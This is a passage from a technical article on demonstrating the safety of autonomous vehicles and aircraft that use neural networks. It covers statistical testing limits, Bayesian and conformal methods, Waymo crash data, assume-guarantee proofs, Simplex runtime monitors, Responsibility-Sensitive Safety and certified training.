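After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about one trial in 100. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses the same calculation to decide how many simulated scenarios to run. It applies the calculation to a set of states that a robot should almost never leave, rather than to an overall failure rate.

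The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe. Calculating that chance would require some belief about the system from before the tests.

For the most critical functions of civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the requirement is still reasonable because, at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.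 Their figure implies that the fleet would fly about 100 million hours in its whole service life, only a thirtieth of the hours needed for the test.

Cars have an easier target but still a demanding one. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. They also worked out the mileage for two harder tasks:

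| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below this, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

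The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. A car that is safer than human drivers may also fail the test. If its death rate is 20% lower than theirs, it has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If its rate is 80% lower, the chance is 55%. Driving the 11 billion miles in the last row would give the car with the 20% lower rate an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers.

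### The argument that testing can never be enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is not enough to estimate a rate.

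Even if engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing a program's first six faults one by one reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

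Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that redundant programs do not fail independently, even when separate teams write them, because some inputs are hard for every team. A wet evening that causes one pedestrian detector to fail is probably hard for another one too. If two programs each had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour and did fail independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Without independence, engineers can measure how often both fail together only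 by running the pair for a very long time.

A developer's past successes add little either. If a company's first n projects all succeed, the chance that its next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by a standard formula. After ten successes, that chance is about 92%, far below the near-certainty that an aircraft needs.

The argument is strongest for systems that act continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, fails at the target rate, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, testers could expect to see its first failure in 16 days. An emergency shutdown system, which rarely acts, is closer to this case than a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second.

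In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument and stood by it, but rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system and the developer's budget. Cheap computing had already made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, they noted, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is accurate and evaluates each result correctly.

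### What the formula assumes

The trials have to be independent. A thousand drives past the same junction on one sunny afternoon repeat nearly the same test, so they provide little evidence about safety on a foggy morning. In 3/n, n should be closer to the number of separate afternoons than to the number of drives.

The software also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini observe that any fix may introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how bad the new fault could be. A strict assessor would therefore restart the count after every change. The American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Quartz, 2026), or about 17 million miles a month. If a developer driving at this pace changed its software every month, a month without a death would show only that the current version's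 death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

Finally, future driving has to resemble the driving in the test. Suppose a fleet covers 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are in heavy rain. Those 2.75 million miles give an upper limit of 109 deaths per 100 million miles in heavy rain, 100 times the limit for the fleet as a whole. The overall limit would be of little use to a city where it rains every other day.

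### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three ignores everything except the test record. Bayesian inference starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no useful belief and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To reach a 50% chance of another million hours without failure, the observer would have to run the system for a million hours without failure or start with a very strong belief in its reliability.

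Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to give credit for prior belief without exaggerating it. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. In the conservative version, the assessor instead states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value a. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the target rate b. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) sets out this method before criticising it.

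If no failures occur, the worst case puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly a, and the rest on rates just above b. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Let b be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and let a be a hundredth of that. The formula then gives these requirements:

| Confidence beforehand that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
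|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A modest prior belief reduces the original 275 million miles by almost nothing. A strong one cuts them by three-quarters, but then most of the final confidence comes from the belief, which needs evidence of its own. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way argues that some prior confidence is realistic because nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

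The method is also very sensitive to failures. In a hypothetical example from Popov, two accidents in 500 miles reduce confidence in a target rate from 2.8% to about one in a million. He considers such extreme pessimism of little practical use.

### When some miles are harder than others

Popov's main criticism applies to any calculation that treats all miles alike. His example divides driving into five conditions. The assessor expects 0.0066 accidents per mile in the hardest and 0.0013 in the easiest, and expects the hardest to make up 10% of all driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles in total without an accident.

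An ordinary Bayesian calculation takes this as good news. Its confidence that the overall accident rate is at most 0.002 per mile rises from 41% to 56%. Popov's multivariate model keeps a separate estimate for each condition and combines them:

overall rate = sum over conditions of (share of miles) × (accident rate)

In this model, the confidence falls to 36%. The cars drove 127 of their 500 miles in the hardest condition, which raises that condition's expected share of driving from 10% to 23%. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, but the average rate rises from 0.0023 to about 0.0025 because the expected share of hard driving is now larger. With the original shares, the average would have fallen to about 0.0020.

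Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't account for this effect either. For a stricter target of 0.001, it leaves the confidence at its starting value of 2.8%, while the multivariate model lowers it to 2.3%. A method can therefore use conservative assumptions about the failure rate and still overestimate how favorable the conditions are.

The example is pessimistic only because it treats the test miles as evidence of how people will use the cars. If engineers deliberately sent the cars to the hardest streets, that choice doesn't change how customers drive. The shares should then come from customer data, and a clean record on those streets is good news. The model also assumes that success in one condition is no evidence about the others. Popov acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, but he finds the opposite extreme, in which a dry mile counts fully as evidence about snow, harder to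 justify.

Popov had no field data detailed enough to test the model, but his advice to record miles and accidents separately for each condition does not depend on the invented numbers. In a 2026 talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, he added that a fleet's average mix of conditions may differ considerably from any one car's. He proposes sharing what is learned about each condition across cars, but calculating each owner's risk from the mix of conditions that owner's car drives in.

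### Conformal prediction

Accident counts don't show how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction, which Wang and colleagues tried on learned equations of motion, uses the sizes of past errors to set a limit on the next one. It treats the network as a black box and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

For the braking car of the first section, an engineer could drive n approaches and record the network's largest overestimate of the distance in each. The engineer sorts these n values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable error rate α. The limit q is the value in position

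k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and for the next approach,

P(largest overestimate ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is a counting argument. If the new approach is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks among all the errors. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 999 old approaches and an α of 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 3.2 m, the next approach stays within 3.2 m with a probability of at least 99%.

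A braking system needs a much smaller α, and therefore much more data. Position k exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1, so an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 approaches. This is about a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set can produce a limit that is too low. To be 95% confident that errors exceed the largest recorded value at most one time in a million, the engineer again needs about 3 million approaches.

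The counting argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the n + 1 approaches is equally likely. Neighbouring frames of one video are too alike for this, so the example counts whole approaches. Moving to a foggier city breaks exchangeability, and the recorded errors no longer apply once the network is retrained. The guarantee also averages over conditions. If wet evenings make up 1% of the approaches, the network could exceed the limit on every one of them and still meet the 99% guarantee.

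### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo publishes crash figures for its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The figures come from reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The benchmark for human drivers comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

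The comparison counts crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers, because counting crashes per mile would make a robotaxi look more dangerous than human drivers with the same record. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has one crash in 100 miles. Its crash rate is twice as high, even though each of these drivers, human or robotaxi, crashed once in 100 miles.

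| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169. There were nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

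The 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths is based on very few crashes. The published figures imply three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large improvement.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. Its fleet has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths, and the national rate it uses includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo instead cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, though the results depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes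 when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The comparison could be biased in either direction. The injury benchmark is adjusted for the estimated 32% of crashes that are never reported to the police, but this estimate is national and may not fit these cities. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. On the other hand, robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. This can't explain the airbag figures, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

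The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its service with recent car models and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

The figures do not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas has much snow. Quartz reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The figures also combine many software and hardware releases, so they describe the service's history better than its latest version. They are strong evidence that injury crashes on these streets have been much rarer with these cars than with human drivers, but they do not show how the cars would perform on an icy motorway.

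### The case for evidence from operation

Every proof in the earlier sections depends on some description of the world, such as a limit on sensor error, a set of equations or a generator that stands in for a camera. A crash record needs no such description, because it reflects the real cameras and brakes, the network as the car's computer runs it, and the way other drivers respond. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers in other fields allow for a gap between description and reality by making a product stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no clear equivalent of extra strength. The proof itself may also be wrong, and discovering that it is wrong does not show how often the system will fail.

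By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini saw better tools for formal proof but still no systematic record of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without one, an assessor can't say how much confidence a proof deserves in practice.

Driving on real roads has this advantage. Simulated tests, including the accelerated ones in the previous section, lose much of it because they also need a model of the traffic and the sensors. But real driving provides evidence only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars went on sale, whatever methods developers used beforehand. They recommended pilot projects with shared liability, and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

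## Can a proof cover the whole system if it treats the network as a black box?

A proof can cover the whole system while treating the network as a black box if it assumes a limit on the network's errors. The braking proof in the first section assumes that the distance estimate is never more than 5 m too high. Engineers then need separate evidence that errors from the camera and network stay within that limit.

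### Assume-guarantee reasoning

This way of dividing a proof is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Let M₁ be the controller, the brakes and the physics, and let M₂ be the camera and the network. P is the safety property, and A is an assumption about the network's outputs, such as the 5 m limit. The rule is:

- if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds
- and M₂ satisfies A
- then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

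Ordinary formal methods can establish the first line, because M₁ contains no network. The second line is still as hard to prove. Proofs about images cover only small neighbourhoods of recorded ones, so most of the evidence has to be statistical. The division still helps, because a crash now requires the network to break A. If the network does so in at most one approach in a million, and the model of the brakes is right, the car crashes no more often than that. Engineers can also test A on recorded images with known distances, without putting a car at risk. Fränzle's *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?* proposes a similar combination of statistical guarantees about perception with the system's architecture and the laws of physics.

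An assumption can be stricter than necessary, as the 5 m limit is while the obstacle is still far away. The braking car is safe if the network reports 40 m or less at least once before the true distance falls to 35 m. The weakest assumption is the least demanding condition that still guarantees P, so a network is safe in this system if and only if it meets that condition.

### Generating the assumption for a taxiing aircraft

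*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that derives the weakest assumption automatically. The paper applies it to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's heading error and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

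In the simplest version, the position is left, centre or right, and so is the heading, which gives the network nine possible outputs. The controller responds to each output by going straight, turning left or turning right. The analysis has four steps:

1. Check the controller and the aircraft with a perfect network, to expose design errors that have nothing to do with perception. There were none.
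2. Let the network output anything at all, and find every sequence of events that ends in a violation.
3. Trace each violation back to the last estimate that led to it, and forbid that estimate at that point.
4. Keep everything else. The result is a diagram of all the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right. It must turn left at once, and three of the nine outputs produce that command. One is correct, and the other two get either the position or the heading wrong, which does no harm here. The researchers' industrial partner uses conditions like this to help define requirements for the network.

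These conditions refer to the aircraft's true position, which nobody knows during operation. The researchers therefore generated a second assumption, to be used as a runtime monitor, that refers only to the network's estimates. It has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. In the model, the starting point is known and each command has an exact effect, so the monitor can compute the true position from the commands alone. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would add a small error at every step, and the computed position would drift away from the true one.

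The method worked well with finer detail. With 303 possible outputs, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the program reduced it to a monitor with 301 states in 82 seconds.

The monitor aborts the run when the network produces a forbidden estimate. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the researchers found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The model also ends at the abort, so it does not cover how the aircraft then stops safely.

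### From forbidden errors to error rates

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) calculate how often the network's errors lead to a violation. For each true state of the aircraft, they count how often TaxiNet gives each estimate on recorded images. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the equations of motion to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Standard software can then calculate the probability of a violation exactly, however large the network is.

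TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate chain for each lighting condition, whereas earlier work had pooled all the images. They summarised 20 time steps of each chain in a table that gives, for every starting state, the probability of a violation and of each possible end state. Multiplying the tables gives these probabilities for any sequence of bright and dark periods.

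| Lighting in two successive periods | Highest probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images in both periods | 30.7% |

All these figures assume that the aircraft is at least 90% likely to start on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

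Engineers often don't know the sequence of conditions in advance. Suppose that in every period, whatever the light, the probability of a violation is at most ε, and that an aircraft without a violation ends the period in a condition where the same limit applies again. Then the probability of a violation over k periods is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright periods with an ε of 1%, this bound reaches 63% after 100 periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, the researchers proved the condition with an ε of 30.6%, so the bound is 52% after two periods and 97% after ten. The bound can be much higher than the true probability. It is most useful when ε is zero, as it was for a simulated model racing car on tracks made only of straight segments.

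Watson and colleagues advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. The probabilities could also be too low, because the chain draws a new error at every step. A smear on a real lens might cause the same error 20 times in a row, and repeated errors in one direction steer an aircraft off the taxiway faster than scattered ones.

### Deriving the limits from a simulator

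Both TaxiNet studies require a readable model of the controller and the aircraft. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, need only a simulator of the complete system, which they treat as a black box. They describe the perception component by a few performance figures η, such as its typical error or field of view, and search for the set

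{η : P_fail(η) < γ}

where P_fail is the failure probability and γ is the highest acceptable value. A designer can then choose any component whose figures fall in this set.

The program lets each simulation result count partly towards neighbouring combinations of figures, since similar sensors usually lead to similar failure rates. This avoids the thousands of simulations that a simple search would run for every combination. The program learns from the data how far this sharing is justified, and adds a combination to the safe set once it calculates a 95% probability that the failure rate is below γ.

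For a pendulum balanced with a camera, the exhaustive search took 4.4 million simulations. The new method found most of the safe combinations in 500 simulations, though after 2,000 it had also accepted two unsafe ones. The researchers then applied it to camera-based collision avoidance for aircraft, using two numbers to describe how detection falls off with distance and one for the field of view. They set γ at 0.3 near-collisions per encounter, which is fine for a demonstration but would be far too high for real aircraft.

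The result is a statistical estimate of average performance, not a proof. A detector could meet the required detection rate and still miss every white aircraft against a cloud.

### Known logic, unknown vehicle

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) treats the vehicle, rather than its controller, as the black box. The code that decides when to brake is often short and readable, but the vehicle's motion depends on hundreds of parameters that nobody can reduce to clean equations. The tool therefore takes a diagram of the driving modes, such as cruising, braking and changing lane, with the times at which the car may switch between them. A simulator supplies the motion within each mode.

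The tool needs to know how far apart two runs can drift if they start close together. It looks for constants K and γ (here a growth rate) that satisfy

distance at time t ≤ distance at the start × K × e^(γt)

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, so the tool only has to find a line that lies above all the sampled points. It then widens one simulated run into a tube by the allowed distance and checks whether the tube touches an unsafe state. If K is 1 and γ is 0.1 per second, runs that start within 1 m of each other stay within 1.65 m for five seconds.

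With 300 independent samples, the theory gives 95% confidence that the line fails on less than 1% of points, which matches the rule of three. In the experiments, lines learned from more than 20 runs held for over 99.9% of the points in 1,000 new runs. But a proof needs the line to hold at every point. Sampling can support that assumption but can't establish it, so a verdict of "safe" still depends on assuming it.

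The tool took 21 to 217 seconds on a laptop to settle each of eight problems. It found that an overtaking manoeuvre was safe when the other car started about 15 m ahead, but could end in a collision when that car started about 5 m ahead. These models represent perception only as timing, such as the range of times when emergency braking may begin. An engineer would still have to show that a camera network detects the obstacle within that time range.

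### Simplex: a proof that leaves the network out

Runtime protection checks each action before it takes effect, so it doesn't require a limit on the planner's errors. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller, or fallback, need not match the learned controller's functions, so a car's fallback might only brake to a stop.

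The proof uses a set R of recoverable states. R contains no unsafe state, and the fallback never takes the system out of R. At each step, the monitor uses the equations of motion f to predict the next state f(x, u) from the current state x and the proposed action u. The action goes ahead if the prediction is in R, and otherwise the fallback acts. A system that starts in R is therefore still in R after every step, whatever the network proposes. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

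Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its planner outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would cover 2.0 m and reach 20.2 metres per second. It would then travel 10.1 m during the half-second delay and another 25.5 m while braking. The monitor should therefore allow the action only if the obstacle is at least 37.6 m away.

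*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) starts with the states from which the fallback can restore stable operation, removes those that violate a safety constraint, and requires the fallback to keep the system within the rest. The monitor must also wait a minimum time before returning control to the learned controller, so that the system can settle.

The proof still needs the correct dynamics, a working fallback and the true state. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car in the example needs 63.1 m, and a monitor set for a dry road would act 25 m too late. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) warns that such guarantees weaken when state estimates are out of date or the dynamics model is wrong. They also weaken when the learned controller expresses its actions in a different form from the proof.

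A monitor can also intervene too early. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rules that need the least computation look only one control period ahead and become too conservative when the certificate they rely on is restrictive. Other designs calculate reachable states while the system runs, which can enlarge the permitted region but takes more computation.

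### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the recoverable states depend on what other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a car surrounded by others can't guarantee that none of them will hit it. The paper proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of a driver's duty of care, whose first rule is not to hit someone from behind. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the aim is for the car never to cause an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

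For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B.

With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives the 35 m from the first section. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5, a = 2 and b = B = 8, the distance is only 12.8 m, because the front car also needs room to stop. If the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 4 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 40.4 m.

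When the gap falls below d, the car must make a "proper response", such as braking at b or harder. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules with a mathematical theorem guaranteeing that following them prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies versions of the model, including one for two cars that meet head-on in the same lane and share responsibility for stopping.

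RSS can therefore supply both the switching condition and the fallback for a Simplex monitor. It works with any planner, but it relies on assumptions about other drivers. If the driver ahead brakes harder than B, or hits a wall and stops at once, the distance may be too short. A very large B would cover these cases, but it would leave gaps so long that other cars would keep filling them.

### When the monitor misses the same obstacle

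The RSS formula also needs the position and speed of the car in front. If those come from the camera network and it fails to detect a lorry, the monitor calculates a large gap and lets the planner drive on. The theorem is still correct, but the monitor has applied it to inputs that wrongly describe an empty road.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes involving automated driving with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a white trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result. The review doesn't establish that these errors caused the crashes, and four cases are too few to estimate a rate. But the cases show that missing an obstacle altogether is a realistic failure, and a 5 m limit on the distance error doesn't cover it.

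Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor its own perception. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and an algorithm that groups the returning points by geometry, with no neural network. The task is easier than the network's, because avoiding an obstacle doesn't require knowing what it is. The researchers could therefore analyse when the algorithm is certain to detect something. In their simplified example, it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

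y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. If a were 0.002 and b were 0.02 m, the car would detect anything at least 10 cm high within 40 m. With the braking figures used above, it could then safely drive at up to 21.6 metres per second. In simulation, the researchers switched off the network's detection of obstacles to test whether the safety layer responded. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the design to air taxis.

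This is the strongest answer to the shared-perception problem, because it replaces the unproved network with a component engineers can analyse. But the guarantee holds only under the stated constraints on the lidar and the obstacles, and someone has to check that those constraints are met on the road.

### How independent are two sensors?

Two sensors, like the redundant programs in the previous section, may fail on the same hard cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on ordinary software in which a diverse pair of programs was typically 10 to 100 times as reliable as a single one. If a camera and a lidar each missed one obstacle in 10,000, a gain of that size would mean that both missed between one in 100,000 and one in a million. If their failures were independent, both would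 miss only one in 100 million. Different sensors may do better than different programs, but engineers would have to measure that.

Retraining can also reduce the benefit of pairing two sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. Yet it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had classified correctly before. If a retrained camera network fails in the cases where it used to compensate for the lidar, the pair may get worse even though the camera network has improved. The Simplex proof doesn't need to be repeated after retraining, but any estimate of how often both sensors fail together does.

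*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists shared clocks, internal states and control authority as ways, besides shared sensors, that a monitor and a planner can fail together. It recommends testing failed handovers and measuring both how often the system stays available and how much harm the monitor prevents.

### Detecting unfamiliar images, and the cost of false alarms

Another option is to keep the camera network and add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data. When it flags one, the system can slow down, take another reading or hand over to the fallback.

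Another reading may not help, because successive images of a dark taxiway are nearly identical and the detector may reject them all.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of the dangerous images and 1% of the others. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, and a camera that takes ten images a second sets off a false alarm about every ten seconds.

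*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible states, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. An unclear image therefore restricts the choice of actions without necessarily stopping the vehicle. The guarantee is still statistical, because a 99% set leaves out the true state in up to one reading in 100 on average.

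None of these methods helps if the perception model can't represent the hazard. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a danger that the model leaves out. This is a reason to prefer monitors that don't learn from the same data. A safety-case template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguishes three such monitors, for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour.

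Bloomfield and colleagues' 2020 tests on an automated golf cart show how a monitor can go wrong in practice. The camera network often labelled a printed picture of a car as a bed. The lidar, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there. The distance estimates also fluctuated, so the cart sometimes received a brake command when the obstacle was still at a safe distance. One such command was enough to stop the cart completely. The fully virtual tests had also produced scattered distance estimates, but none of the other faults.

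A needless stop is a nuisance on private land but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. The researchers proposed having the cart brake only after several brake commands in a row. That would filter out isolated errors but delay every genuine stop. With ten readings a second, waiting for three commands instead of one adds 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, which uses up most of the 5 metres that the braking proof allows for perception errors.

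## Can a trained network's internals be made usable as safety evidence?

The monitors and error limits in the previous section don't involve examining the network's internals. Engineers could instead train a network so that a verifier can prove more about it, or study a finished network until they know how it computes its answers. Both approaches require access to the weights, which outside assessors often lack.

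### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. For local robustness, the important figure is the highest loss anywhere near an example:

worst loss at x = max of loss(N(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

Nobody can calculate this maximum quickly for a large network. Adversarial training uses a lower bound instead. An attack program searches for an x′ with high loss, and the training algorithm lowers the loss there. The attack may miss the worst x′, and a verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust even when it is.

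Certified training bounds every unit's value over the whole neighbourhood around a training example, often with the simple interval method, and calculates the highest loss those bounds allow. It then adjusts the weights to lower this upper bound. The true worst loss can't exceed the bound, so a low enough bound proves that the network is robust at that example.

This also changes how the network computes its answer. Both of these small networks output x:

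ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, the interval method gives an exact range of −1 to 1 for the first network. It gives a looser range of −2 to 2 for the second, because the terms share an input. Nothing in ordinary training favours either network, but certified training favours the one with the tighter bounds.

The price is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues publish figures for Kaulen's six image classifiers, which he trained in this way, with ε measured in brightness steps:

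| Images and ε | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified correct and stable | Check ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
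| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At standard width, the CIFAR-10 network for eight steps is 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the network for two steps. Certified training itself causes some of that drop, because it penalises a network with a loose bound even when its true worst-case loss is low.

At two steps, the wide network is more accurate but has fewer certificates. This does not show that it is less robust, because if every unfinished check had ended in a proof, its certified share would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network.

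A pedestrian detector with proven stability against slight changes in brightness, but this much less accuracy on clear images, would probably make a car less safe. The trade-off looks better for controllers with a few meaningful inputs, such as the robot controller that was much faster to verify after training on sets of states.

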